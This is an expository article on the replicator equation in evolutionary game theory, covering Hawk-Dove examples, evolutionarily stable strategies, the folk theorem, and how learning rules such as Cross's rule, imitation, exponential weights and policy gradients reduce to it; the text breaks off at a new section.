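# Trial-and-Error Learning and the Replicator Equation: When a Learner Converges to an Interior Equilibrium

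## Games, equilibria and the replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory studies how a mix of strategies changes over time when strategies with high payoffs become more common. The mix may describe a population whose members copy or inherit successful strategies, or a single agent that repeats successful actions. The field's main tool is the replicator equation, which gives the rate at which each strategy's share grows or shrinks. Biologists formulated it in the 1970s for animals that inherit their behaviour, and it is still the field's most widely used equation, according to *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025). Some simple rules of trial-and-error learning lead to approximately the same equation, so theorems about it are relevant to learners too.

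In many games, no single action is best to use all the time. The game-theoretic solution is then a mixture in which every action has some probability. Whether a learner that knows nothing of the theory reaches this mixture depends on the game.

### Payoffs and mixed strategies

These games have two players, each of whom picks one action from a finite list. The entry in row i and column j of the payoff matrix A is what action i earns against action j. A game is symmetric if the players are interchangeable, meaning that they have the same actions and the same payoff matrix. A game between a buyer and a seller is asymmetric. *Evolutionary Games and the Replicator Dynamics* (Mendoza-Palacios and Hernández-Lerma, 2024) uses symmetric games to model encounters within one population and asymmetric games to model encounters between several populations, each with its own actions and payoffs.

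A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities x = (x₁, ..., xₙ), one for each action, that sum to 1. Against an opponent who plays the mix x, action i earns on average

(Ax)ᵢ = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + ... + aᵢₙxₙ.

A player who also uses the mix x earns the weighted average of these numbers, x·Ax = x₁(Ax)₁ + ... + xₙ(Ax)ₙ. The mix x can describe either a population in which a share xᵢ of members always plays action i, or individuals who each vary their own play. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, note both readings and use the same mathematics for both. For a learner, xᵢ is the current probability of choosing action i.

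The running example is the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals compete for something they both want. A Hawk fights for it, while a Dove makes a threatening display but retreats if the other attacks. Two Hawks injure each other, two Doves in effect share, and a Hawk that meets a Dove takes everything.

| | Against Hawk | Against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | −1 | 2 |
| Dove earns | 0 | 1 |
| Hawk earns, rescaled | 0 | 1 |
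| Dove earns, rescaled | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The lower two rows come from adding 1 to every payoff and dividing by 3, which puts all of them between 0 and 1. Some learning rules need payoffs in this range. Cross's rule, for instance, raises the probability of the action just taken in proportion to the payoff received, so a payoff of 2 could push a probability above 1. The rescaling preserves the order of payoffs and of average payoffs, so the best replies stay the same. All payoffs from here on are rescaled.

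### What an equilibrium does and does not pin down

In a symmetric game, a mix x is a Nash equilibrium if no other mix is a better reply to x than x itself. In symbols, z·Ax ≤ x·Ax for every mix z. The equilibrium is strict if every other mix z does worse against x than x does.

Neither pure strategy is an equilibrium in Hawk-Dove. Against an opponent who always plays Hawk, Hawk earns 0 and Dove earns 1/3. Against one who always plays Dove, Hawk earns 1 and Dove only 2/3. That leaves mixtures. With two actions a single number is enough to describe the mix, so let x be the probability of Hawk. Then Hawk earns 1 − x on average and Dove earns (2 − x)/3. The two are equal when x = 1/2, where each earns 1/2, and this is the only symmetric equilibrium of the game. (If the players have separate roles, "one always Hawk, the other always Dove" is an equilibrium too. That matters for two separate learners,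 and not for a strategy that meets itself.)

The payoffs in this example are equal because all the actions a player plays with positive probability at a Nash equilibrium must earn the same payoff. If one earned less than another, the player could raise the average payoff by moving probability from the worse action to the better one, so the original mix would not be a best reply. At an interior equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, all of a player's actions therefore earn the same payoff.

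If all actions earn the same, so does every mixture of them. Against an opponent who plays Hawk half the time, a player earns 1/2 by playing Hawk always, never, or 37% of the time. John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 economics prize with Nash, discussed this problem in a Nobel seminar recorded in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). He noted that a player at a mixed equilibrium has infinitely many other best replies, and thought such equilibria "potentially unstable" for this reason. A learner that has reached the right mixture gets no higher reward for keeping to it, so the equilibrium gives it no incentive to stay.

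If anything holds the learner at the interior equilibrium, it must be the way payoffs change once the mix has drifted. Suppose the learner plays against copies of itself, and the probability of Hawk rises to 0.6. Hawk now earns 0.4 and Dove about 0.47, so learning pushes the mix back towards the equilibrium. In a coordination game, each of two actions earns 1 against itself and 0 against the other. This game also has an interior equilibrium at one half, where both actions again earn 1/2, so a player at the equilibrium can't tell the two games apart. But if the probability of the first action rises to 0.6, that action earns 0.6 and the other earns 0.4, so learning pushes the mix further from the equilibrium.

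In his 1950 doctoral thesis, John Nash described how players might reach an equilibrium without working it out. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951), the standard published account, omits the idea, but the economist Jörgen Weibull quoted the relevant pages of the thesis at the Nobel seminar. Nash imagined a large population for each position in the game, with players drawn at random from these populations. The players need not know the structure of the game or be capable of complex reasoning; they only "accumulate empirical information" on how well each pure strategy does. They will then use only the strategies that do best, so the average behaviour in the populations forms an equilibrium. Nash called this the "mass-action" interpretation.

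Nash's argument is close in spirit to evolutionary game theory, but it assumes from the outset that each strategy has a stable average frequency. It shows that if behaviour has settled, it has settled on an equilibrium, but it doesn't show whether behaviour settles at all. That requires an account of how behaviour changes over time.

### The replicator equation

The replicator equation is such an account:

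dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax), for each action i.

The left side is the rate of change of action i's share. In the bracket, (Ax)ᵢ is the action's payoff against the current mix and x·Ax is the average payoff over the whole mix, so the share grows when the action does better than average and shrinks when it does worse. The factor xᵢ makes the change proportional to the action's current share, as one would expect if actions spread by copying or inheritance. A rare action therefore grows slowly in absolute terms even when its payoff is very high, and an action with share zero stays at zero.

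Taylor and Jonker obtained the equation from population growth. Let nᵢ be the number of individuals who play i, and let it grow at a rate equal to the payoff (Ax)ᵢ. The total population then grows at the average rate x·Ax. The share xᵢ is nᵢ divided by the total population, so its growth rate is the growth rate of nᵢ minus that of the total, which is the bracket above. Taylor and Jonker had offspring in mind, but from the start they gave a second possible mechanism, that individuals switch to strategies that are doing well. Hofbauer and Sigmund note in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003) that the same equation had appeared earlier in population genetics and in work on chemical networks. Its present name dates from a 1983 paper by Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund.

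This is the one-population equation, because x describes both players. It models a population whose members play each other, or an agent that plays against copies of itself. Two separate learners playing each other require a pair of such equations, called the two-population equation, and behave differently.

The bracket depends only on payoff differences. Adding a constant to a whole column of A raises every action's payoff and the average payoff by the same amount, so the constant cancels. In the Hawk-Dove rescaling, adding 1 therefore has no effect on the motion, and dividing by 3 slows it to a third of its original speed.

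For two actions the equation simplifies. The average payoff is x times the first action's payoff plus (1 − x) times the second's, so the first action's lead over the average is (1 − x) times its lead over the second action. This gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)((Ax)₁ − (Ax)₂).

In Hawk-Dove the lead of Hawk over Dove is (1 − x) − (2 − x)/3 = (1 − 2x)/3, and so

dx/dt = (1/3)x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

The right side is positive when the probability of Hawk is between 0 and 1/2 and negative when it is between 1/2 and 1, so the mix moves toward one half from either side. It slows as it approaches, because the payoff difference that drives the motion disappears at the equilibrium. A learner that starts with Hawk at 0.1 reaches 0.4 after about 11 units of time and 0.49 after about 25. Close to the equilibrium, the remaining distance shrinks by roughly a sixth per unit of time.

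The coordination game gives dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1), in which the last factor has the opposite sign. As a result, x goes to 0 from any start below one half and to 1 from any start above it. Hofbauer and Sigmund list only one other possibility for two actions, apart from the trivial case in which both always earn the same. In that remaining case there is no interior equilibrium, and one action takes over from every mixed start.

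### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Maynard Smith and Price (1973) found a way to tell attracting equilibria from the other kind by comparing payoffs alone, a few years before anyone had applied the replicator equation to games. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, they wanted to explain why animals of the same species so often fight by harmless rules. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without using their fangs. Maynard Smith and Price looked for a strategy that benefits the individual, whereas the usual explanation was that restraint is good for the species. Once most of a population has adopted such a strategy, no rare "mutant" strategy does better. They called this an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS.

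In precise terms, a strategy p is an ESS if two conditions hold for every other strategy q:

1. q does no better against p than p does: q·Ap ≤ p·Ap.
2. If q does equally well against p, then p does better against q than q does against itself: p·Aq > q·Aq.

One can see where the conditions come from by letting a small share ε of mutants playing q into a population that plays p, as Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, do. Everyone now meets p with probability 1 − ε and q with probability ε. The residents' lead over the mutants is

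(1 − ε)(p·Ap − q·Ap) + ε(p·Aq − q·Aq).

When ε is small, the left-hand term outweighs the other unless it is exactly zero, in which case the outcome depends on the rare meetings with mutants. At an interior equilibrium the left-hand term is always zero, because every strategy is an equally good reply. So for the equilibria that matter here, the first condition holds automatically and only the second needs to be checked.

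Take p to be the half-and-half mix in Hawk-Dove, and let q play Hawk with some other probability y. Both earn 1/2 against p. Against q, Hawk's lead over Dove is (1 − 2y)/3, and p plays Hawk more often than q by the amount 1/2 − y. Multiplying these gives

p·Aq − q·Aq = (2/3)(1/2 − y)²,

which is positive whenever y differs from 1/2, so the mix is an ESS. The reason is easy to put in words. Mutants who are too fond of Hawk create a situation in which Hawk pays badly, and they play it more than the residents do. The same calculation for the coordination game gives −2(1/2 − y)², which is negative, and the half-and-half mix there is not an ESS.

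Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen pairings of five strategies, rather than using the two-action game that is now standard. The strategies were Hawk, a peaceable Mouse, a Bully, a Retaliator that fights only when attacked, and a Prober-Retaliator that occasionally tests its opponent. Against Hawk, Hawk averaged −19.5 and Mouse averaged +19.5, so Mouse can invade a population of Hawks. They identified Retaliator as an ESS. But Mouse and Retaliator both earned 29.0 against Retaliator, and both earned 29.0 against Mouse, because neither ever starts a fight. Retaliator therefore narrowly fails the strict inequality in the second condition, which the same paper states a page later. Because of this tie, nothing stops Mouse from drifting upward in numbers, and Maynard Smith and Price calculated that once it passes 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliator replaces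 Retaliator as the main type.

### Stability and the folk theorem

The ESS is a static test that only compares payoffs. To connect it with learning, we need terms for how paths of the replicator equation behave near a rest point, a mix at which all the rates of change are zero.

A rest point is stable if paths that start close enough to it stay as close as one likes. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and all paths that start near it converge to it. It is globally stable if it is stable and every path converges to it, provided that the actions used at the rest point all have positive probability at the start. This condition is needed because the equation cannot bring back an action with probability zero. A rest point that is stable but not asymptotically stable is neutrally stable, as when nearby paths circle it forever. Usage varies, and in Taylor and Jonker's paper "stable" means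 that nearby paths converge.

In Hawk-Dove, the equal mix of Hawk and Dove is globally stable. The two pure strategies are also rest points, since an action used alone has no other action to be compared with. They are unstable, however, because even a tiny share of the other action grows.

Four general links tie rest points to Nash equilibria. They go by the name of the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory, and Hofbauer and Sigmund state them as follows, in slightly different words:

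1. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
2. Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.
3. If a path that starts with every action in use converges to a rest point, that point is a Nash equilibrium.
4. Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.

Every equilibrium is a rest point of the replicator equation, because each action in use earns the average payoff, so the bracket in its equation is zero, and each unused action has xᵢ = 0. A strict equilibrium is always pure, and its one action earns more than every other by a definite margin. It therefore still earns more when the mix is close to the equilibrium, and the other actions die out.

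The results that infer a Nash equilibrium from the dynamics share a short proof. If a rest point is not a Nash equilibrium, some action would earn more than the average there. That action must be unused, since every action in use earns exactly the average. It still earns more than the average near the rest point, so any positive share of it grows exponentially there. A path with every action in use therefore cannot converge to the rest point, and paths that start nearby with a small share of the unused action move away.

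None of the four implications holds in reverse. All-Hawk is a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium. The half-and-half mix in Hawk-Dove is asymptotically stable but not strict, because no mixed equilibrium is strict. A Nash equilibrium can also be neither stable nor the end of any path that starts with both actions in use. An example is "always A" in a game where both players earn 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. It is a Nash equilibrium because no action earns more than 0 against A. But if B has any positive probability y, that probability grows at the rate y²(1 − y), and the path converges to "always B".

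Interior equilibria can also be unstable. The interior equilibrium of the coordination game repels all nearby paths. Hofbauer and Sigmund give a version of rock-paper-scissors in which every path that starts with all three actions in use, except the equilibrium itself, approaches the boundary and never converges.

These links do not depend on the exact form of the replicator equation. Weibull showed at the Nobel seminar that, for a broad class of imitative rules, every stable point is a Nash equilibrium, and so is the limit of any path that starts with every action in use. The main requirement is that whenever any actions would earn more than the average, at least one of them has a positive growth rate.

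The folk theorem is of limited help for an interior equilibrium. The only part that guarantees convergence requires a strict equilibrium, and an interior equilibrium is never strict. The other parts restrict where a learner can come to rest but do not show that it will. The ESS conditions are more useful here because an interior ESS is globally stable under the replicator equation. Taylor and Jonker observed that with two actions, the asymptotically stable points are exactly the evolutionarily stable strategies. This equivalence fails with three actions. Cressman and Apaloo point to variants of rock-paper-scissors whose interior equilibrium attracts every nearby path although it is not an ESS.

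## From trial and error to the replicator equation

Taylor and Jonker derived the replicator equation from births in a large population. A single learner instead has one list of probabilities, takes one action at a time and sees one payoff, which depends partly on luck. Yet if the learner uses that payoff in a very simple way to update its probabilities, they change, on average, exactly according to the equation.

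### Cross's rule

The economist John Cross published the rule in 1973, building on a psychological model of learning that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller had introduced in 1951. Each trial has four steps:

1. The learner draws an action at random, choosing action i with probability xᵢ.
2. It receives a payoff r between 0 and 1.
3. It raises the probability of the action it took, i, by θr(1 − xᵢ).
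4. It lowers the probability of every other action j by θrxⱼ.

The step size θ is a number between 0 and 1. The chosen action's probability xᵢ rises by θr(1 − xᵢ), a fraction θr of its remaining distance to 1. The other probabilities add up to 1 − xᵢ and each shrinks by the fraction θr, so together they lose the same amount and the total stays at 1.

The learner needs to know only its own action probabilities, the action it took and the payoff it received. It doesn't need to know the payoff matrix, the opponent's action, or even that it has an opponent.

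Under this rule, any positive payoff, even 0.1, immediately raises the probability of the action that earned it. A low-paying action becomes less likely over time only because better actions gain more probability when the learner tries them. As in the replicator equation, an action with probability zero stays at zero unless one adds some exploration to the rule.

Cross's rule can also be defended on its performance. *Pigouvian Algorithmic Platform Design* (Norman, 2023), a study of firms that let algorithms set their prices, cites a 2004 result by Tilman Börgers, Antonio Morales and Rajiv Sarin. They showed that any learning rule that improves the learner's performance from each period to the next in a constant environment must be a generalised form of Cross's rule, in which the learner may first multiply the payoffs by constants and add other constants to them.

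### The average effect of one trial

Let uᵢ be the average payoff of action i against the opponent's current mix, and let ū = x₁u₁ + ... + xₙuₙ be the learner's average payoff. When the opponent also uses the mix x, uᵢ is (Ax)ᵢ and ū is x·Ax.

The probability of action i can change in two ways. With probability xᵢ the learner takes action i, and xᵢ then rises by θuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average. With probability xⱼ it takes some other action j, and xᵢ then falls by θuⱼxᵢ on average. The expected change in xᵢ is therefore

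xᵢ · θuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − (sum over j ≠ i of xⱼ · θuⱼxᵢ)

= θxᵢ(uᵢ − xᵢuᵢ − (sum over j ≠ i of xⱼuⱼ))

= θxᵢ(uᵢ − (sum over all j of xⱼuⱼ))

= θxᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

This is the right side of the replicator equation multiplied by θ. The factor xᵢ here reflects how often the learner tries the action, whereas in a population it reflects the number of parents. Only average payoffs appear because the rule is linear in r.

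For a learner that plays against copies of itself, suppose that the opponent in each trial draws its action from the learner's current probabilities. The learner updates those probabilities from its own payoff, and the next opponent uses the new ones. A single list x then describes both sides. (Two learners that merely start with the same mix are another matter. Each updates from its own luck, so their mixes soon differ.)

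Take Hawk-Dove with the probability of Hawk at x = 0.2. Hawk earns 0.8 on average and Dove earns 0.6, so the average payoff is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64. The expected rise in the probability of Hawk is θ × 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.64) = 0.032θ. A single trial, however, never produces this change. It has one of four outcomes:

| Learner | Copy | Probability | Learner's payoff | Change in probability of Hawk |
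|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Hawk | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Hawk | Dove | 0.16 | 1 | +0.800θ |
| Dove | Hawk | 0.16 | 1/3 | −0.067θ |
| Dove | Dove | 0.64 | 2/3 | −0.133θ |

Hawk is the better action at this mix, yet its probability falls in four trials out of five. It rises on average because the rare large gains slightly outweigh the frequent small losses. The standard deviation of the change in one trial is 0.337θ, more than ten times the mean. Over many trials, the mean total change grows in proportion to the number of trials and its standard deviation only with the square root, so the two are equal after about 110 trials.

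The scatter also depends on how one scales the payoffs, so two games with the same replicator paths can differ greatly in difficulty for a learner. Suppose one halves every payoff and adds 1/2, so that all payoffs lie between 1/2 and 1. The replicator equation then follows the same paths at half the speed. But the learner now receives a substantial reward whatever it does. The expected rise drops to 0.016θ, the standard deviation increases slightly to 0.359θ, and the learner needs about 500 trials instead of 110.

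### The theorem of Börgers and Sarin

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that the learner follows the replicator equation when the steps are small. Averaging over a single trial isn't enough to show this, because each trial changes the probabilities from which the next one starts. Börgers and Sarin wanted a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory, and their result is still the standard link between that theory and learning.

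The theorem concerns two learners who play each other repeatedly and both use Cross's rule. Let A and B be their payoff matrices and x and y their mixes. The two-population equation is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay) and dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ((Bx)ⱼ − y·Bx).

As Norman restates the theorem, the learners start from the same probabilities x(0) and y(0) whatever the step size θ. For any fixed finite time t, if θ goes to zero and the number of trials m varies with it so that mθ goes to t, then the learners' probabilities after m trials converge in probability to x(t) and y(t), the solution of the equation from the same starting point. Convergence in probability means that, for any positive margin of error, the chance of a larger error goes to zero.

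Rescaling time gives each trial a duration of θ. A learner with a smaller step size moves less in each trial but makes more trials per unit of time, so its average speed stays the same, while the random variation around that average shrinks. In the Hawk-Dove example, a learner with θ = 0.01 makes 100 trials in one unit of time. Starting from 0.2, its probability of playing Hawk rises by about 0.032 on average over those trials, with a standard deviation of about 0.034. At θ = 0.0001, the learner makes 10,000 trials in the same time, and the average rise is still 0.032, but the standard deviation is only 0.003. The same reasoning applies to a learner matched with copies of itself and leads to the one-population equation.

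The theorem fixes t first and then makes θ small, so it does not determine where learning ends up. Small early errors can grow, so a step size that keeps the learner close to the equation until time 25 may be too large for time 1,000, and there may be no positive θ that works for all times. In Hawk-Dove, where the equation leads from 0.1 to 0.49 by time 25, a learner with a small enough step will very probably be near 0.49 after 25/θ trials. Its final state depends on a different limit, in which θ stays fixed and the number of trials goes to infinity. In that limit, chance can carry the learner to a pure strategy even though the equation leads away from it.

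*Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen et al., 2015) surveys the work that grew out of this result. Researchers have since found similar equations, many with extra terms, for other reinforcement learning algorithms and for games in which the situation changes from one round to the next.

### Probability matching

An extra term can appear even within the Bush-Mosteller family of rules. In the working paper of the same title, Börgers and Sarin give conditions under which the learning model has the replicator equation as its limit, and examine cases where these conditions fail. In those cases, the replicator process is still an important part of the limit, but the limit also includes a second effect, which they call "probability matching".

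Someone who matches probabilities chooses each action as often as that action is the best one. Rivas (2011), in *Probability Matching and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that psychologists and experimental economists have repeatedly reported this behaviour, although it earns less than always choosing the action most likely to be best, and proves that reinforcement can produce it.

One way to get the effect is to let bad outcomes discourage. Suppose that in each trial exactly one of two actions succeeds, the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. Let x be the probability of taking the first. A learner that uses Cross's rule, with a payoff of 1 for success and 0 for failure, changes x by 0.4θx(1 − x) on average, so x tends toward 1. Now let a failure move the learner toward the other action by the same rule by which a success moves it toward the action taken. Whatever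 the learner does, its mix then moves toward the action that would have succeeded. The expected change is

θ(0.7(1 − x) − 0.3x) = θ(0.7 − x),

and on average x settles at 0.7. The learner succeeds in 58% of trials, where it could have succeeded in 70%. One can split the expected change into the replicator term 0.4θx(1 − x), which comes from the successes, and a remainder θ(0.7(1 − x)² − 0.3x²), which comes from the failures and holds the learner back from the edge.

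The learner in this example keeps using both actions forever, at a mix that is not an equilibrium of any kind. Persistent mixing alone is therefore poor evidence that a learner has found an interior equilibrium.

Börgers and Sarin (2000), in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, study learners that treat a payoff as encouraging only if it exceeds an aspiration level. This level moves toward the payoffs the learner has experienced. The adjustment can help in the long run, because a learner whose aspiration level is too high would be dissatisfied with even the best available strategy. In many decision problems, though, probability matching still keeps the learner from maximising its payoff.

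### Copying people who earn more

The replicator equation can arise in a population without births and without anyone learning from their own payoffs. Suppose each person keeps playing the same action but occasionally gets a chance to change it. The person then looks at a randomly chosen member of the population. If that member earns more, the person copies their action with a probability proportional to the payoff gap, and otherwise keeps their current action. Economists call this rule proportional imitation, after work by Karl Schlag. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, credit it to an earlier paper by Dirk Helbing.

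Their derivation counts the people who switch. During a short interval δ, a share δxᵢxⱼ of the population plays i and gets to look at someone who plays j. If j earns more, a fraction uⱼ − uᵢ of them switch to j. The same share plays j and looks at someone who plays i, and a fraction uᵢ − uⱼ of them switch if i earns more. Only one of the two flows is ever positive, and in either case the net flow from j to i is δxᵢxⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ). Adding up over all j gives

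change in xᵢ = δxᵢ × (sum over j of xⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)) = δxᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

In a population with 20% Hawks, a Dove that gets a chance to switch sees a Hawk with probability 0.2 and copies it with probability 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Doves make up 80% of the population, so the share of Hawks rises at the rate 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032. Cross's rule gave the same number, but here the randomness averages out across many people at each moment, while for a single learner it has to average out over time.

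The people in this model compare average payoffs, which they might not know, but they can use the payoffs from their latest encounter instead. Some Hawks that have just met another Hawk and earned nothing will then switch to Dove after seeing a Dove that did better. The flow toward Hawk becomes 0.0512 and a return flow of 0.0192 appears, but the net flow is still 0.032. This works because the probability of copying is proportional to the difference in payoffs. If people always copied anyone who did better, however slightly, the net flow would depend on how often Hawks did better than Doves, not on how much better they did.

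Falniowski and Mertikopoulos also mention a mechanism by Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson in which dissatisfied people imitate others. People with low payoffs are more likely to give up their action, and those who do copy a random member of the population, regardless of that member's payoff. If the rate of giving up is K − uᵢ for some constant K, the net change in xᵢ is again proportional to xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

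### Exponential weights

A learner that can see what every action would have earned has another option. It can keep a running total of payoffs for each action, and choose actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these totals. Computer scientists call this method exponential weights, multiplicative weights or Hedge. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, study it directly in continuous time. If yᵢ is the score of action i, then

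dyᵢ/dt = uᵢ and xᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / (exp(y₁) + ... + exp(yₙ)).

The formula that turns scores into probabilities is the softmax function. Taking logarithms gives

ln xᵢ = yᵢ − ln(exp(y₁) + ... + exp(yₙ)).

The derivative of the left side is (dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ. On the right, the derivative of yᵢ is uᵢ, and the derivative of the logarithm of the sum is the average of the uⱼ weighted by xⱼ, which is ū. Multiplying both sides by xᵢ gives the replicator equation again, with no approximation.

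The derivation also shows that the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on its starting value and on the accumulated difference between their payoffs. The sum of exponentials is the same for every action, so it cancels in the ratio, and ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) rises at the rate uᵢ − uⱼ. For example, when the probability of Hawk goes from 0.1 to 0.4, the odds of Hawk against Dove go from 1/9 to 2/3, a factor of 6. Hawk must have accumulated ln 6, or about 1.79, more payoff than Dove during that change, however long it took.

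Mertikopoulos and Sandholm explain the exponentials as a compromise between scoring well and keeping the mix even. A learner that only maximised its total score would put all its probability on the action with the highest total so far. If it instead maximises its average score minus a penalty of x₁ ln x₁ + ... + xₙ ln xₙ, which is lowest when the mix is even, the softmax formula gives its probabilities. A different penalty leads to a different equation. With a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities, a learner can drop an action completely in finite time and pick it up again later.

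In the exact version, the learner must know the payoffs of actions it did not take. A learner that doesn't know them can divide the payoff it received by the probability of the action it took, and add the result to that action's score only. For example, a learner that plays Hawk with probability x = 0.2 and earns 1 would add 5 to Hawk's score. The estimate is right on average, since the learner plays Hawk only one time in five, but it is very noisy for rare actions. The Roth-Erev rule, in which the learner adds up only the payoffs it received and chooses actions in proportion to their totals, also leads to the replicator equation, but at a different speed.

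### Why the ordinary policy gradient gives another equation

Many modern reinforcement learning systems store a preference, or logit, for each action and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. A policy gradient method adjusts the logits in the direction that raises the expected payoff fastest. The probabilities then change more slowly than under the replicator equation, and with three or more actions they also follow a different path.

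After taking action i and earning r, the simplest policy gradient learner raises the logit of i by θr(1 − xᵢ) and lowers every other logit by θrxⱼ. These are the same amounts as in Cross's rule. But Cross's learner adds them to its probabilities, and the policy gradient learner adds them to its logits. On average, the logit of action i therefore changes at the rate xᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where exponential weights would have given uᵢ. The softmax function then brings in the factor xᵢ a second time. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write the resulting equation as

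dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(xᵢ(uᵢ − ū) − (sum over j of xⱼ²(uⱼ − ū))).

For two actions it reduces to dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²(u₁ − u₂), which is the replicator equation multiplied by 2x(1 − x). In Hawk-Dove the mix still goes to one half, but it moves at about a third of the replicator speed at x = 0.2 and about a fiftieth at x = 0.01. An action that has become rare therefore recovers very slowly, even once it is the best one.

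Hennes and colleagues used matching pennies to demonstrate the problem. In this game, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. They had the opponent play heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest, and measured the learner's regret, which is how much less it earned than the best single action would have over all rounds. The regret of exponential weights stayed almost constant however long the game was. The policy gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even though they tuned its step size separately for each game length. When they gave the learner a third action that always lost, the policy gradient's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Their remedy leaves out the step through the softmax function, so that the factor xᵢ enters only once.

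The natural gradient also leads to the replicator equation. The ordinary gradient measures the length of a step by how far the logits move, which is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. The natural gradient measures it by the change in the probabilities, using the Fisher information matrix F. For softmax probabilities, F has xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on the diagonal and −xᵢxⱼ elsewhere. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) contains a short proof of this result. The ordinary gradient, with entries xᵢ(uᵢ − ū), is F multiplied by the list of payoffs u. The natural gradient multiplies this by the inverse of F, which leaves u. (F has an inverse only if one ignores constants added to all logits at once, which do not affect the probabilities.) Each logit then grows at the rate uᵢ, as in exponential weights, so the probabilities follow the replicator equation.

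The same proof points to a difference when payoffs are fixed and two actions tie for best. The replicator equation keeps the ratio of the two actions' probabilities constant, while the ordinary gradient shifts the ratio further toward the action that started with more probability.

### A whole population of learners

So far the equation has described either one learner with a changing mixed strategy or many people who each play a single action. Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, combine the two by studying a large population in which every member has its own mixed strategy and updates it by Cross's rule. Describing this population requires the whole distribution of mixed strategies, not just their average. Lahkar and Seymour derive an equation for this distribution, which they call the replicator continuity equation. The ordinary replicator equation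 is the special case where all members start with the same mixed strategy.

With two actions the continuity equation is fairly simple. Let p(x, t) be the density of members whose probability of the first action is x. All members face the same population and hence the same average payoffs u₁ and u₂, so each one's x moves at the rate x(1 − x)(u₁ − u₂). The density moves along with them:

∂p/∂t = −∂/∂x [p · x(1 − x)(u₁ − u₂)].

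Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, compared predictions of this kind with simulations of 1,000 agents. One of their games was the El Farol bar problem, in which going to a bar is worthwhile only if it isn't too crowded. The average probability of going settled near 60%, the threshold at which the bar became crowded, and the predictions still held when the researchers changed this threshold during the run.

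The equation also shows how the average mix m of the population moves. Averaging x(1 − x) over the members gives m(1 − m) − V, where V is the variance of their mixes, and so

dm/dt = (m(1 − m) − V)(u₁ − u₂).

Diversity among its members slows a population down. At m = 0.2 in Hawk-Dove, a population in which everyone plays Hawk with probability 0.2 moves at a rate of 0.032. If half the members never play Hawk and the other half play it with probability 0.4, the variance is 0.04 and the rate drops to 0.024. If a fifth of the members always play Hawk and the rest always play Dove, the variance is 0.16 and the rate is zero, because nobody ever tries the other action. Hu and colleagues note that there are countless rest points of this kind. A population of imitators with the same split between Hawk and Dove would still move at 0.032, because its members learn from one another.

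Lahkar and Seymour also found a two-action game in which the members remain different forever although their average converges to the mixed equilibrium. In Hawk-Dove, for example, the logarithm of each member's odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), changes at the rate u₁ − u₂, which is the same for everyone, so the ratio between two members' odds never changes. Suppose half the population starts with a Hawk probability of 0.1 and the other half with 0.3. The average rises from 0.2 to the equilibrium value of 0.5, where Hawk and Dove have equal payoffs and learning stops. At that point, one half plays Hawk about 34% of the time and the other about 66%. No individual has learned the equilibrium mix, but none has a reason to adjust because every mix has the same expected payoff against this population.

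With three actions, diversity can affect the outcome as well as the speed. It slows the growth of some actions more than others, which changes the path of the average. Lahkar and Seymour showed that in three-action coordination games, the equilibrium a population reaches depends on how varied its members were at the start.

Earlier work by Vincent Crawford had shown that mixed equilibria are unstable when individual players use reinforcement-type rules against each other. Hopkins (1995), in *Learning, Matching and Aggregation*, accepted this result but had already proved that in a large population whose members meet at random, the population's average mix of strategies converges to any regular ESS from all starting points close enough to it. Every interior ESS is regular, so the result covers them all.

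## A single learner: fixed payoffs, and payoffs that depend on its own strategy

The simplest setting for Cross's rule has no opponent at all. Suppose one learner chooses between two actions that pay 0.6 and 0.4 on average, whatever it has done before. The first action always leads by 0.2, so its probability x follows

dx/dt = 0.2x(1 − x).

The right side is positive at every x between 0 and 1, so the learner moves toward the better action from any mixed start, and no interior point attracts it. x rises from 0.5 to 0.99 in about 23 units of time. With more than two actions, the learner eventually chooses the best one almost all the time, unless several tie for best.

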